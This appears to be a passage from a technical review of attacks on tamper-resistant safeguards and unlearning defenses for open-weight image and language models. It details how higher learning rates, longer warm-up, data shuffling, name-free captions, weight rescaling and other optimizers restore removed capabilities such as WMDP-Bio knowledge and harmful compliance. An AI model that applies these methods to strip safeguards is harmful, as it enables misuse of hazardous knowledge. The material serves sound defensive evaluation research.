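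In one attack, the attacker searched for tiny changes to the training images that would spread their features over more directions and help a probe trained on the changed images classify unchanged ones well. Against the condition-number method, each pixel value changed by at most 1 on the 0–255 brightness scale. Li and colleagues scored each simulated probe on images not used to train it, to keep the search from simply encoding the labels in the training images. As a control, they added random noise of the same size, which requires no access to the model.

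| Dataset | PR, undefended | PR, immunized | PR with random noise | PR with altered images | SGR before | SGR with altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Cars | 2.02 | 1.49 | 2.03 | 3.20 | 21.0 | −2.3 |
| Food-101 | 2.47 | 1.81 | 1.81 | 3.23 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Flowers-102 | 2.26 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 2.11 | 5.6 | −1.4 |
| VMMRdb-196 | 1.76 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.48 | 35.6 | 26.6 |

The altered images raised the participation ratio on every dataset, while noise changed it only on Stanford Cars. Protection disappeared on Stanford Cars and Flowers-102 and roughly halved on Food-101. On VMMRdb-196, the ratio recovered only about half of the drop caused by immunization, and three quarters of the protection remained.

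The two measures seem to move together, but spread is not the whole explanation. On Stanford Cars, noise alone returned the participation ratio to the undefended level, yet the SGR stayed positive. The search optimized for both accuracy and spread, so its success could be due more to optimizing for accuracy.

All these ratios are also far below 512, the value that full whitening would give in a 512-dimensional space. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues did not subtract the mean from the features. ResNet18's features are never negative, so they share a large average component, which can dominate the ratio. The attack thus evened out the few strongest directions at most and did not come close to whitening the features.

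The altered images also weakened CLAMP. Its SGR fell from 38 to 17 on Stanford Cars, from 21 to 5 on Flowers-102 and from 5 to 3 on Food-101, and it ended at −9 on VMMRdb-196. Li and colleagues also trained the undefended networks on the same altered images, to check that the SGR had not fallen merely because the images harmed those networks. In the attack on the condition-number method, the undefended networks' accuracies changed by less than one point.

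### Attacks on protected image generators

The SGRs below are averages over the five artists, calculated from Li and colleagues' results. Individual figures often varied by several points between random seeds.

| What the attacker changed | IMMA | CLAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0 | 29.5 |
| Random noise on the pictures | 16.3 | 26.3 |
| Pictures from a different generator | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| Pixel changes computed from the immunized model | 12.6 | 23.5 |
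| Captions that describe the style without naming the artist | 9.1 | 23.6 |
| New pictures, pixel changes and new captions together | 6.2 | 15.5 |
| Attention weights rescaled by a factor of ten | 8.1 | 9.6 |
| Learning rate three times the default | 6.8 | 20.6 |
| Learning rate ten times the default | 3.5 | 9.2 |

Raising the learning rate tenfold, the simplest change to make, weakened the defenses more than all three changes to the data combined. The undefended models hardly responded to the higher rate, so the drop came from the immunized models learning the style better. Knowledge of the model contributed less, since random noise had about half the effect of the computed pixel changes against both defenses.

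The SGR understates how much a defense visibly changes the pictures, because even unrelated pictures have some measurable similarity. In the Van Gogh test of IMMA, the defense lowered one of the three similarity scores from 0.83 to 0.80 and another from 0.49 to 0.35. The average SGR was only 18, yet the sample pictures from the immunized model had visibly lost the style. A fall in SGR from 20 to 3.5 can therefore mean that a lost style has been recovered.

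The new captions may have worked because they omit the protected artist's name, to which much of the defense was apparently attached. Li and colleagues found that immunization had amplified that name 58 to 111 times in the layers that connect text to image, but other artists' names only 11 to 15 times.

In a further test, the defender prepared for new captions by immunizing with five different ones. IMMA's average SGR against name-free descriptions was 8.8, no better than before. But all five captions contained the artist's name, so this test provides little evidence about a defender who also trains on name-free descriptions. Preparing for a higher learning rate did not help either. When the defender simulated the attacker's tripled rate, the average SGR was 6.0 for IMMA and 14.7 for CLAMP, slightly lower than without the preparation.

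The attacker rescales the attention weights by multiplying some matrices in each attention layer by a factor and dividing others by the same factor. This changes the starting point of training but leaves the layer's output the same. A LoRA update of a given size then has more effect when applied to the shrunken matrices and less when applied to the enlarged ones. This is much like giving each kind of matrix its own learning rate, which may be why the results resemble those of a higher learning rate.

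MIMA, tested on four groups of two or three artists, had an average SGR of 20.8 against the expected attack. Using captions without names reduced it to 8.2, and raising the learning rate tenfold reduced it to −5.3.

In CLAMP's language-model test, the attacker appended text, optimized against the immunized model, to each harmful training request. For the one of the three models where it worked least well, the rate of harmful answers after fine-tuning rose from about 1% to 60%. The undefended model reached 58% with the same altered data, so CLAMP no longer had an advantage. However, the undefended model had reached only about 6% after ordinary fine-tuning. The original attack was therefore weak even without a defense, and CLAMP's SGR of 80 against it reflected a difference of about five percentage points.

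### Other tests of IMMA

Rosati and colleagues independently tested IMMA on a version of Stable Diffusion from which developers had erased Van Gogh's style. LoRA training brought the style back within ten epochs. After 50 epochs, the three SGRs were 3, 7 and 2, and the last two varied by about 15 points between runs, so the results were indistinguishable from having no protection.

Li and colleagues obtained 4, 28 and 21 on the same three measures for the same artist, with a very similar attack. Part of the difference may come from timing. Li and colleagues averaged over the whole run, which would make a defense that mainly delays learning look better, while Rosati and colleagues scored only the end. Each group also made its own immunized models, and IMMA's results may vary between immunizations.

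IMMA did better at keeping a model from relearning to produce nudity. Rosati and colleagues counted detections by an automatic classifier:

| Model | Nudity detections |
|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 346 |
| After erasure | 59 |
| After erasure and LoRA training | 311 |
| After erasure, IMMA and LoRA training | 128 |

They report this as a 63% reduction relative to the original model. Relative to the unprotected model after the same LoRA training, the reduction is 59%. IMMA therefore blocked more than half of what the attacker would otherwise have regained, but detections still more than doubled from their level before the attack. This attack used only one learning rate, the default that Li and colleagues later multiplied by ten.

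*GIFT* (2025) introduced a rival defense for image generators and compared it with IMMA across 26 immunized models. GIFT better preserved the models' ability to draw safe concepts, and its developers say that, unlike IMMA, it does not need a separate immunization for each fine-tuning method. In their test, a LoRA adapter could not restore the erased knowledge. Rosati and colleagues, however, conclude from GIFT's published results that enough training steps still defeat it.

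Neither the IMMA team nor the condition-number team appears to have replied to Li and colleagues, whose paper is only weeks old. Zheng and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that their theory covers only linear features and linear probes, and they presented their results on deep networks as evidence of potential despite that gap. Chris Thomas, who helped develop CLAMP, is a co-author of the new paper, which finds such defenses unreliable.

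## Learning-rate sweeps and routine changes in training

Raising the learning rate weakened the defenses on image generators more than any change to the pictures did, and similar changes have undone defenses on language models. Everyone who fine-tunes a model must choose a learning rate, a schedule and training software, so an attacker can use settings the defender didn't test without knowing that the model has a defense.

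### Shuffling the data and trying again

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the developers' tests of RepNoise and TAR. They attacked the released models, at first with the developers' code and settings.

The code for testing RepNoise presented the training examples in a fixed order and always picked the most likely next word when generating answers, so repeating a test gave the same result. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. The published scores fell within the range of the new ones. But at the two highest of the three learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as an undefended Llama 2 model after the same attack.

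TAR's results varied in the same way. Its developers had reported that two of three attacks failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on WMDP-Bio to about 45%. A library error, apparently the one they later corrected, had kept their code from shuffling the data. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran each attack five times, every attack exceeded 60% in its best run. The model had scored about 70% before TAR.

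At that time, the TAR paper claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In the published version, Tamirisa and colleagues claim that attackers cannot remove the safeguards "even after hundreds of steps".

In an MIT master's thesis, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) also found that the same attack on TAR succeeds from some initializations and fails from others. Everyone downloads the same weights, but other starting conditions can vary, such as the order of the data and the random initial values of LoRA's added matrices. Zhang concludes that TAR makes a model harder to tamper with than it would be with no safeguard, but that one successful run is enough for misuse.

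### A standard trainer and a gentler start

Qi and colleagues then replaced the defenders' training code with a widely used Hugging Face trainer. Against RepNoise, the attacks became more consistent and left the defended model as harmful as the undefended one. The original code had computed the loss on padding, the filler added to make short examples as long as the longest one in their batch, so it partly trained the model to predict filler. The new trainer computed the loss only on the answers. Qi and colleagues also changed how the model generated its answers, so the trainer may not explain the whole difference.

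Qi and colleagues found another flaw in the RepNoise test. About 75% of the test questions also appeared in the data that the defender and the attacker had trained on. When they repeated the attack with training and test sets that did not overlap, RepNoise again did no better than the undefended model.

The learning-rate schedule mattered most for TAR. Many training runs begin with a warm-up, in which the learning rate rises gradually from near zero. Qi and colleagues lengthened the warm-up in one of the original attacks and then let the rate decline instead of holding it constant. The modified attack recovered most of the lost accuracy every time, whereas the original sometimes failed, and each run needed about as much computation as before.

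In the original attacks, the gradients became extremely large within the first few steps and the loss shot up. With the longer warm-up, the loss fell smoothly. Qi and colleagues suspect that the large gradients cause large, damaging updates, and that TAR therefore relies on instability at the start of training.

AdamW's update rule suggests an additional explanation. Its rescaling limits the immediate effect of a very large gradient, but the running average of squared gradients it uses decays slowly. If a parameter's first gradient is 1,000 times larger than all the later ones, then with the common setting β₂ = 0.999, its updates are still about 39 times smaller than normal after 500 steps. An early spike could therefore damage the model and slow its recovery, and a warm-up that prevents the spike would avoid both problems. Such a slow recovery would fit the plateau of about 500 steps that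 Tamirisa and colleagues observed.

### Recovering knowledge without harmful data

Some of the knowledge that TAR was supposed to remove came back without any training. The first released TAR model scored 24% on WMDP-Bio, about the same as guessing. Adding the beginning-of-text token raised the score to 40%. When Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's chat format and had people or GPT-4o read the answers from its full replies, the model scored above 45%.

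TAR's developers later traced the problem to biology texts that had slipped into the data meant to preserve general ability. They removed these texts and released a second version, which stayed between 24% and 28% in all four prompt formats that Qi and colleagues compared. But it often answered harmless biology questions, such as "What is microbiology?", with strings of unrelated word fragments. Its accuracy on grade-school math problems was 5%, compared with 74% for the original model. It also complied with more harmful requests in general, 32% instead of 22% on one benchmark and 19% instead of 4% on another.

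Even the second version kept much of the knowledge. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned it only on text from the retain set, which should not have taught it anything about biological weapons, yet its WMDP-Bio accuracy largely recovered. Training on 100 harmless examples also made the RepNoise model answer many harmful questions again. Unrelated training data could not have restored information that a defense had removed. These results fit a defense that makes existing knowledge hard to reach under particular training conditions.

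### Five learning rates

Rosati and colleagues varied the learning rate, whose peak Qi and colleagues had kept the same when they changed TAR's schedule. They attacked ten earlier defenses using AdamW with standard settings at five learning rates, from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, and ran each combination with three random seeds. The target was 60% accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and runs that didn't reach it ended after 510 steps. Domenic Rosati, who led this study, had also led the development of RepNoise.

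The table gives the average number of steps to reach the target for seven of the ten defenses, or the average final accuracy where the runs did not reach it. ELM, RMU and NPO are unlearning methods without special protection against fine-tuning.

| Model | Lowest rate | 5 times | 8 times | 10 times | 30 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended Llama 3.1 | 93 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| ELM | 120 | 33 | 30 | 23 | 20 |
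| RMU | not reached (56%) | 40 | 33 | 30 | 23 |
| RepNoise | not reached (47%) | 40 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| NPO | not reached (51%) | 66 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| NPO-SAM | not reached (46%) | 73 | 46 | 43 | 63 |
| TAR | not reached (31%) | 126 | 76 | 66 | 66 |
| Deep Ignorance, strong filter | – | – | – | not reached (48%) | 126 |

At the lowest learning rate, RepNoise and TAR both withstand 510 steps, but at five times that rate, RepNoise lasts 40 steps and TAR 126. Testing only the lowest rate would therefore overstate how well both defenses hold. These rates are ordinary for fine-tuning. At the highest rate, which lies between the two that TAR's developers used in their simulated attacks, TAR lasts only 66 steps.

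That result contradicts the developers' tests, in which AdamW at the simulated learning rates left accuracy at 25% after 500 steps. The two groups may have tested different TAR models, since Rosati and colleagues list theirs as based on Llama 3.1 and the developers released one based on Llama 3. The variation between seeds and schedules that Qi and colleagues found could also explain much of the difference.

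TAR's success at the lowest rate may be partly due to the 510-step limit. AdamW moves each parameter by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so the rate times the number of steps is a crude measure of how far the weights could have moved. With one step at the lowest rate as the unit, attacks on TAR reached the target after 630, 608 and 660 units at the three middle rates. If the same distance were enough at the lowest rate, the attack would need a little over 600 steps, just beyond the limit. This extrapolation is uncertain, because attacks on RepNoise and RMU reached the target after 200 units at the second rate but not after 510 at the lowest. However, one of the developers' own attacks on TAR also supports the step-limit explanation, because it used twice the lowest rate and reached 60% within 500 steps, or 1,000 units.

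The sharpness-aware training in NPO-SAM added little to plain NPO. It gained seven steps over plain NPO at the second learning rate, at most three at each of the next two, and 17 at the highest. One would expect this if AdamW moves the weights out of the small protected region almost immediately.

Deep Ignorance, the data-filtering method, lasted longest among the earlier defenses at the highest rate, but its average of 126 steps is far below the 10,000 that its developers reported. The blank cells matter for judging it because Rosati and colleagues found that learning rates below 10⁻⁵ are ineffective even on the unfiltered version of that model. Resistance at those rates would therefore not show whether filtering works. The unfiltered model would also be the right comparison at the higher rates, rather than Llama.

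Measuring attacks by this target may overstate how much the models learned. Undefended Llama started at 48% and passed 60% within 10 to 30 steps at all but the lowest learning rate. That is probably too little training to teach much biology, so some of the gain likely came from practice with the question format. A filtered model could improve this way too, without acquiring all the missing knowledge.

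The step counts for the ordinary unlearning methods are similar to those in an earlier study that Domenic Rosati co-authored. In that study, *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning can undo state-of-the-art unlearning within 16 steps.

### Searching for the strongest attack

A sweep changes one setting, but settings interact. For example, a learning rate that is too high for small batches may suit large ones. Hossain and colleagues therefore varied several settings together in TamperBench's 40-trial searches. They measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which gives higher scores to answers that are specific and convincing as well as compliant.

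Five of the 21 models in the main comparison were versions of Llama 3 with published defenses. Representation rerouting (RR) disrupts the model's internal representations of harmful content, and CRL extends this with contrastive learning. ReFAT and latent adversarial training (LAT) perturb the model's internal activations during training. The fifth defense was TAR.

TAR had the largest effect on the worst case, lowering the score from 0.88 to about 0.76. But the TAR model scored only 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Part of this gap arose because the model didn't always answer in the requested form, and a more lenient grader raised its score to 24%. Because StrongREJECT gives convincing answers higher scores, some of TAR's apparent resistance may reflect a less capable model. CRL preserved general ability but lowered the worst case only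 from 0.88 to 0.87. It was more useful against harmless fine-tuning that accidentally weakens refusals, reducing the average score from 0.35 to 0.26.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three models with 8 billion parameters each, using the default settings from the original papers. On two of these models, Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD left the average harmfulness score across malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. CTRL and T-Vaccine reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores to below 10%, yet attackers still obtained average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70. In a smaller search, larger undefended models were no safer, scoring 0.86 (32 billion parameters) and 0.93 (70 billion) after LoRA training on harmful examples.

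A separate experiment shows that how well a defense appears to work depends heavily on the strength of the attack. Several of these defenses came from papers that assumed a weaker attacker, so Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps with only 2% harmful data and tuned the settings of two defenses. Booster then cut the harmfulness score on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07, and an implementation of TAR cut it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama 3. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defenses scored at least 0.82. A developer who tested only the weak attack could accurately report a large improvement from Booster, but that result would be relevant to a customer with mostly harmless data, not to someone training on harmful examples alone.

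### Measuring during the attack

Most of these studies report either a final score or the number of steps to a target. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, instead tested each model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack and combined safety and general ability in one score:

TRS(t) = Safety(t) × Capability(t)

Safety is one minus the model's accuracy on WMDP-Bio, and capability is its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The tamper resistance integral (TRI) is the area under this curve, apparently scaled so that the maximum is 1. So a model that stays safe for 400 steps scores higher than one that fails at step 50, even if both end up in the same state.

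Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models with four kinds of training data. Safety and capability declined unevenly and sometimes recovered for a while, so a single test at the end can mislead. An attacker can also save copies of the model during training and keep the best one, so the intermediate scores also matter.

The ranking is harder to interpret. Phi-3-Mini, a small model with no special tamper defense, came first with 0.358, and the TAR model came last with 0.145. TAR's average safety was 0.917, which means it answered about 8% of the WMDP-Bio questions correctly. That is far below chance, so the model probably failed to produce valid answers most of the time. Its average capability was 0.144.

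Rosati and colleagues would count a collapse during the attack as a success for the defender, but the TRI counts it as a failure. Which is right depends on when the damage happens, because a model that is already broken at release harms ordinary users, while damage caused by fine-tuning harms only the attacker. The TRI adds both kinds of damage together, so reporting capability before the attack separately would be more informative.

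Small differences in the TRI also mean little. LAT scored 0.321 and an undefended Llama 3.1 model scored 0.316, a smaller gap than the 0.022 change from using a different batch size on the undefended model. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that the TRI is stable across attack configurations, but they varied only the data and the batch size. Their single learning rate was one of the two in TAR's simulated attacks. Most of the defenses in Rosati and colleagues' sweep failed before step 100 at all but the lowest learning rate, so testing every 100 steps is also too coarse for them.

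### Why the worst case is the right statistic

An attacker who can choose the settings will keep the most successful run, so a test of security should do the same. If s stands for one complete set of choices, including the random seed, the defender needs to know

max over s of harm(s), subject to capability(s) ≥ c and cost(s) ≤ B

The limit c excludes attacks that ruin the model, and B is the attacker's budget.

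An average over attacks depends on which attacks the tester includes. Qi and colleagues point out that 20 of the 28 attacks in an early version of the TAR paper were variations on one kind of fine-tuning with the same dataset. Only two used LoRA, which defeated the defense. If two attacks out of 28 reach 65% and the rest stay at 25%, the average is 28%. Adding more failed variations would lower the average further without making the model safer.

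Averaging over seeds hides failures in the same way. In Rosati and colleagues' sweep, an unlearning method called GradDiff lasted 223 steps on average at the second learning rate, with a standard deviation of 248. Those figures are consistent with two runs of about 80 steps and one that reached the 510-step limit. In that case, an attacker who ran all three would have succeeded after about 80 steps.

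The average is still useful for judging the risk of accidental damage, because ordinary users do not search for the most damaging settings. To measure that risk, the developer should estimate how often typical fine-tuning removes the safeguards, which requires a sample of realistic settings.

Taking the maximum favors runs whose scores are high by luck. If 40 runs all had the same true score, and each measurement had a standard error of six points, the highest measured score would exceed the true score by about 13 points on average. A tester can correct for this by scoring the highest-scoring run again on new questions. Rescoring also helps enforce limits on how much ability a model may lose, because random error can let a damaged model pass.

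### What the search costs

A fair estimate of the compute an attacker needs to try many settings includes the failed runs. If each run uses compute C and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the attacker needs 1/p runs on average and uses C/p in total. A defense that fails in only one run out of five (p = 0.2) therefore multiplies the expected compute by five, and 14 runs give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success.

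Each run takes fairly little compute at this scale. Qi and colleagues estimate, only to an order of magnitude, that most of their 1,000-step attacks on TAR took between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. One of the H100 processors they used can sustain roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, so the upper figure equals about 37 minutes of computing. Forty such runs would take the equivalent of about a day on one H100.

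Attackers can also stop unpromising runs early. In Rosati and colleagues' sweep, an attacker who trained five copies of the TAR model in parallel, one at each learning rate, and stopped at the first success would use about 330 steps in total. The same search on the undefended model would use 50. Searching multiplies the number of steps by five for both models, so the attack on TAR still takes between six and seven times as many steps, just as it does when the attacker knows the best rate in advance. Having to search strengthens a defense only if the defense makes good settings rarer or harder to recognize than on an undefended model.

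Qi and colleagues compare this problem to certifying safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A similar rating for a model would specify which settings the testers could change and how much computation they could use, including failed runs. However, a burglar has to spend the 15 minutes on every safe. Because everyone who downloads a model gets the same weights, one attacker can publish working settings or the fine-tuned model, and nobody else has to repeat the search.

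## Changing the optimizer on defended language models

AdamW broke most defenses on language models once testers tried more than one learning rate. But it adapts to past gradients and does not measure curvature, so a different optimizer might do better against a defense that depends on curvature. Rosati and colleagues made the most direct comparison so far. They attacked six defended 8-billion-parameter Llama models using Muon, Sophia and AdaHessian at three learning rates each, and trained an undefended model the same way. The target was again 60% accuracy on WMDP-Bio.

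### Three optimizers against six defenses

The table gives the lowest average number of steps to the target across the learning rates where no run diverged. The AdamW column comes from the earlier sweep.

| Model | AdamW | Sophia | AdaHessian | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 10 | 16 | 56 | 190 |
| RR | 23 | 36 | 56 | 383 |
| RepNoise | 30 | 30 | 45 | 410 |
| RMU | 23 | 46 | 70 | 633 (some runs fell short) |
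| NPO | 40 | 60 | 120 | not reached (55%) |
| GradDiff | 50 | 73 | 313 | not reached (44%) |
| TAR | 66 | 86 | diverged in every run | not reached (30%) |

Rosati and colleagues describe Sophia and AdaHessian as very effective against these defenses, and often more so than Adam. But at their best learning rates, neither needed fewer steps than AdamW on any of the six defenses. The step counts are not quite comparable, because the AdamW runs ended after 510 steps and the others after 765. Batch size may explain the difference, since three passes over the 1,020 training questions take 510 steps at six questions per step and 765 at four. If so, TAR lasted for about 400 questions against AdamW and 340 against Sophia, so the two optimizers were close.

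The claim fits low learning rates better. At its lowest rate, AdaHessian brought RepNoise to the target in 65 steps and RMU in 183, while AdamW at the same nominal rate had not succeeded after 510. AdaHessian also needed no more steps on RR and RepNoise than on the undefended model, and only a quarter more on RMU, so these defenses gave almost no protection against it. An attacker would still do better with AdamW, which was faster on all of these models and does not need extra computation to estimate curvature.

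TAR is the only defense that AdaHessian never broke. Perplexity doubled in every run at all three learning rates, and accuracy stayed near chance. The runs lasted 110 steps on average at the lowest rate, 46 at three times that rate and 33 at five times. If the lowest rate is counted as 1, the rate multiplied by the number of steps rose only from 110 to 165, so the model broke down after the weights had moved a roughly similar distance. This looks more like steady damage than the effect of a learning rate just above the stability limit, but only tests at lower rates could distinguish the two explanations.

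Sophia's results depended heavily on the learning rate. At its lowest rate, it reached the target on all six defended models. At four times that rate, every run on NPO, GradDiff and TAR diverged, as did some runs on RMU and RR, but the undefended model still trained normally. A tester who used only the higher rate would have reported three successful defenses. The Sophia entries for NPO and RepNoise have no reported spread and are probably single runs, as are Muon's entries for NPO and its entry for RepNoise at the highest rate.

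Muon's failures are weak evidence that the defenses work. Even the undefended model did not reach the target at Muon's lowest learning rate, and its training was still speeding up sharply as the rate rose to the highest tested. The update rule suggests a reason. Muon steps along UVᵀ, whose singular values are all 1. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a learning rate of η, that step has length 64η, while a full Adam step, which moves every entry by η, has length 4,096η. Unless the software rescales the step, as some versions do, Muon moves each weight about 64 times less than Adam at the same learning rate. Muon's highest tested rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, would then correspond to about 8 × 10⁻⁷ for Adam, which is below the lowest rate in the AdamW sweep. Most of the defended models also resisted AdamW at that lowest rate.

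Rosati and colleagues take Muon's poor results as a sign that these defenses do not work through bad conditioning, which Muon should be good at correcting. To support that inference, the Muon attack would have to train the undefended model quickly.

### Flat directions for one task

If a defense worked by making the loss steep everywhere, some of the defended model's weight matrices should have unusually large singular values. Rosati and colleagues compared the matrices layer by layer and found almost the same singular values as in the original model, with none above about 15. They consider this unsurprising because the defenders trained with Adam and with losses that preserve ordinary abilities, and both discourage extreme weights.

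They propose that these defenses flatten the loss only along directions that matter for the harmful task. For example, a matrix with singular values 10 and 0.1 multiplies activations by 10 along one direction and by 0.1 along another. A defense could turn the activations for harmful text toward the weaker direction. The matrix would keep its singular values and other text would pass through as before, but training on harmful text would have much less effect.

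A loss with one parameter shows how this interacts with the optimizer. Let x be a weight earlier in the network that affects the output through a gain s:

L(x) = ½(sx − 1)²

The attacker starts at x = 0 and has to reach x = 1/s, which is 0.1 when s = 10 and 10 when s = 0.1. Lowering the gain s from 10 to 0.1 divides the starting gradient by 100 and the curvature s² by 10,000. Plain gradient descent then takes 10,000 times as long at a small fixed learning rate. Adam still moves x by about η per step, but the distance is 100 times longer. Dividing the gradient by the curvature makes the step 100 times longer too, which matches the increase in distance.

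AdaHessian could benefit in this way, and its quick success on RepNoise, RR and RMU fits the explanation. Sophia's success is weaker evidence because Sophia caps each parameter's update at the learning rate. Where curvature is very low, this cap limits the update, and Sophia behaves much like Adam. The results are consistent with this: at 5 × 10⁻⁶, the only low learning rate in both sweeps, Sophia and AdamW were within ten steps of each other on four of the six defenses. Sophia was clearly faster only on GradDiff and TAR.

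The training curves support this more directly. When RepNoise, NPO and GradDiff resisted an attack, the gradients became small and the loss stopped changing. However, gradients on the defended models were often larger than normal at the start, so training seems to reach a flat region of the loss after the first steps rather than start in one.

Rosati and colleagues present the explanation as the one most consistent with their results, but it remains unproved. They report no measurement of how activations for harmful text align with the singular vectors of the weights, or of the Hessian of the harmful loss in these models. The loss on the harmful task could still be steep even with ordinary singular values. Turning activations toward a direction with a large singular value would raise the curvature on that task without changing the singular values, and the large early gradients could be a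 sign of this. Different defenses may also work differently, as AdaHessian's opposite results on RepNoise and TAR suggest.

### Sharpening the loss on purpose

If flatness protects a model, making the loss steeper should remove the protection. Rosati and colleagues tested this with spectral reparameterization, which changes the curvature of the loss without changing the model's outputs. They multiplied the largest singular values of the weights in 20 layers by 10 and added layers to cancel the effect on the output. Their own defense, SpecDef, uses much larger factors.

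The middle columns below show the average number of steps to the target before and after this change. The learning rate for these runs is not stated, but the results on unchanged weights closely match those of AdamW at the lowest rate in the sweep. The last column shows the sweep's results on unchanged weights at five times that rate.

| Model | Original weights | Sharpened weights | Original weights, five times the rate |
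|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| RMU | not reached in 510 | 23 | 40 |
| RepNoise | not reached in 510 | 26 | 40 |
| SimNPO, a variant of NPO | not reached in 510 | 56 | 63 |
| NPO-SAM | not reached in 510 | 70 | 73 |
| NPO | not reached in 510 | 73 | 66 |
| GradDiff | not reached in 510 | 196 | 223 |
| TAR | not reached in 510 | 70 (some runs diverged) | 126 |

Sharpening defeated six of the seven defenses. TAR's result is less clear, since its average accuracy at the end was only 51%.

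These figures fit the flat-direction explanation but don't rule out others. Sharpening also made the undefended model train five times faster, and its effect on the defended models was close to that of a higher learning rate. A small example suggests why. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by ab, with a = b = 1. Setting a = 10 and b = 0.1 leaves the output unchanged, but adding 0.001 to b now changes the product by 0.01 instead of 0.001. An Adam step of the same size therefore has ten times the effect, whether or not the harmful task had an unusually flat loss. The experiment confirms that these defenses fail once each step changes the model enough, which the learning-rate sweep had already shown.

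Researchers could test the specific claim by sharpening only the directions that harmful text uses and comparing the result with an equal change in unrelated directions. If the explanation is right, only the targeted change should help the attacker.

### Are the gradients merely noisy?

A defense could also slow training by making gradients unreliable. If each small batch of harmful examples pushes the weights in a different direction, successive steps partly cancel. Averaging over more examples would help the attacker, because the random error in an average of B independent gradients is proportional to 1/√B.

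Rosati and colleagues tried averaging ten batches before each update, which should cut random error by a factor of about 3.2, and separately tried batches of 64 examples. They report that neither change did much to weaken most of the defenses, but give no figures. Random error is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The gradients could still be wrong in the same way in every batch, which averaging would not fix.

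Deep Ignorance, the model with filtered training data, was the exception. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the version with the strong filter reached only 48% accuracy after 510 ordinary steps. With ten batches of 16 per update, it passed 60% in about 200 steps. Rosati and colleagues suggest that filtering may leave a model with gradients that obscure the direction toward the harmful objective.

But the larger batches also gave the attacker much more training. If each of the 200 steps was one update, the model processed 32,000 questions, or about 31 passes over the training set, compared with three in the original attack. Testing the noise explanation would require keeping the number of questions processed the same. The extra training matters particularly for data filtering, because more passes over the attacker's examples could teach the model missing facts even if the gradients were never noisy.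 The paper also reports, again without figures, that curvature-aware optimizers easily undid this model's protection.

### One learning rate for every optimizer

In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) compared five optimizers on a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters. They used TOFU, a benchmark of questions about fictional authors, so that they could also train a reference model that had never seen the forgotten answers. Besides RMU and NPO, they tested their own method, forget-retain pruning (FRP), which zeroes the weights that matter much more for the forgotten text than for the rest.

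Their measure, extraction strength, runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the model can complete an answer from a short beginning. Each attack made one pass over both forgotten and retained data. All five optimizers used a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and the last row shows AdamW at a fifth of that rate.

| Attack | Reference | RMU | NPO | FRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.085 | 0.062 |
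| SGD | 0.059 | 0.035 | 0.091 | 0.064 |
| SGD with momentum | 0.060 | 0.035 | 0.096 | 0.076 |
| Adafactor | 0.083 | 0.088 | 0.086 | 0.079 |
| AdamW | 0.109 | 0.134 | 0.134 | 0.129 |
| Adagrad | 0.083 | 0.597 | 0.208 | 0.137 |
| AdamW, lower rate | 0.103 | 0.611 | 0.259 | 0.178 |

In Chen and colleagues' learning-rate sweep, AdamW recovered almost nothing from RMU at the lowest rate, 0.61 at a middle rate and 0.13 at the highest. These differences cast doubt on their conclusion that the optimizer matters more than the learning rate. The rate that all five optimizers shared was the highest, at which AdamW damaged every model's general ability. Adafactor did even more damage, while SGD probably moved the weights too little to have much effect.

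Adagrad may have succeeded because it lowers its effective learning rate during training. It divides each step by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients, so after 100 equal gradients its step is a tenth of the first. It did about as well as AdamW did with a suitable learning rate. The experiment therefore compares how well one learning rate happened to suit each optimizer.

Chen and colleagues sensibly treat an attack as uninformative, instead of crediting the defenses, if it recovers little from any of the unlearned models. Each of the eight remaining attacks recovered the least from the FRP model. The three methods also ranked the same under Adagrad as under AdamW at the lower rate, so at least here the better defense did not depend on which effective optimizer the attacker chose. FRP's advantage came with a drop in general ability from 0.59 to 0.41, and ten passes with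 AdamW still raised its extraction strength to 0.75.

The condition number κ also motivates an unlearning defense for image models. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (Tran and Woo, 2026) adds up the excess loss over the whole relearning run and proves that, for gradient descent on a convex loss, this total is at most κ times the starting excess. The method raises the loss on the forgotten data and mixes random weights into the model during unlearning. The proof covers only gradient descent, so it gives no bound for an attacker who relearns with Adam.

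### The defender's own optimizer

The defender also has to choose an optimizer, and this choice affects where in the loss landscape the released weights lie. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, kept the unlearning loss the same and changed the optimizer that minimized it. They rank optimizers by how much information each one uses. Sophia, which uses curvature, ranks above Adam, and Adam ranks above methods that use only the sign of each gradient entry. At the bottom are zeroth-order methods, which compute no gradients and estimate the slope from values of the loss:

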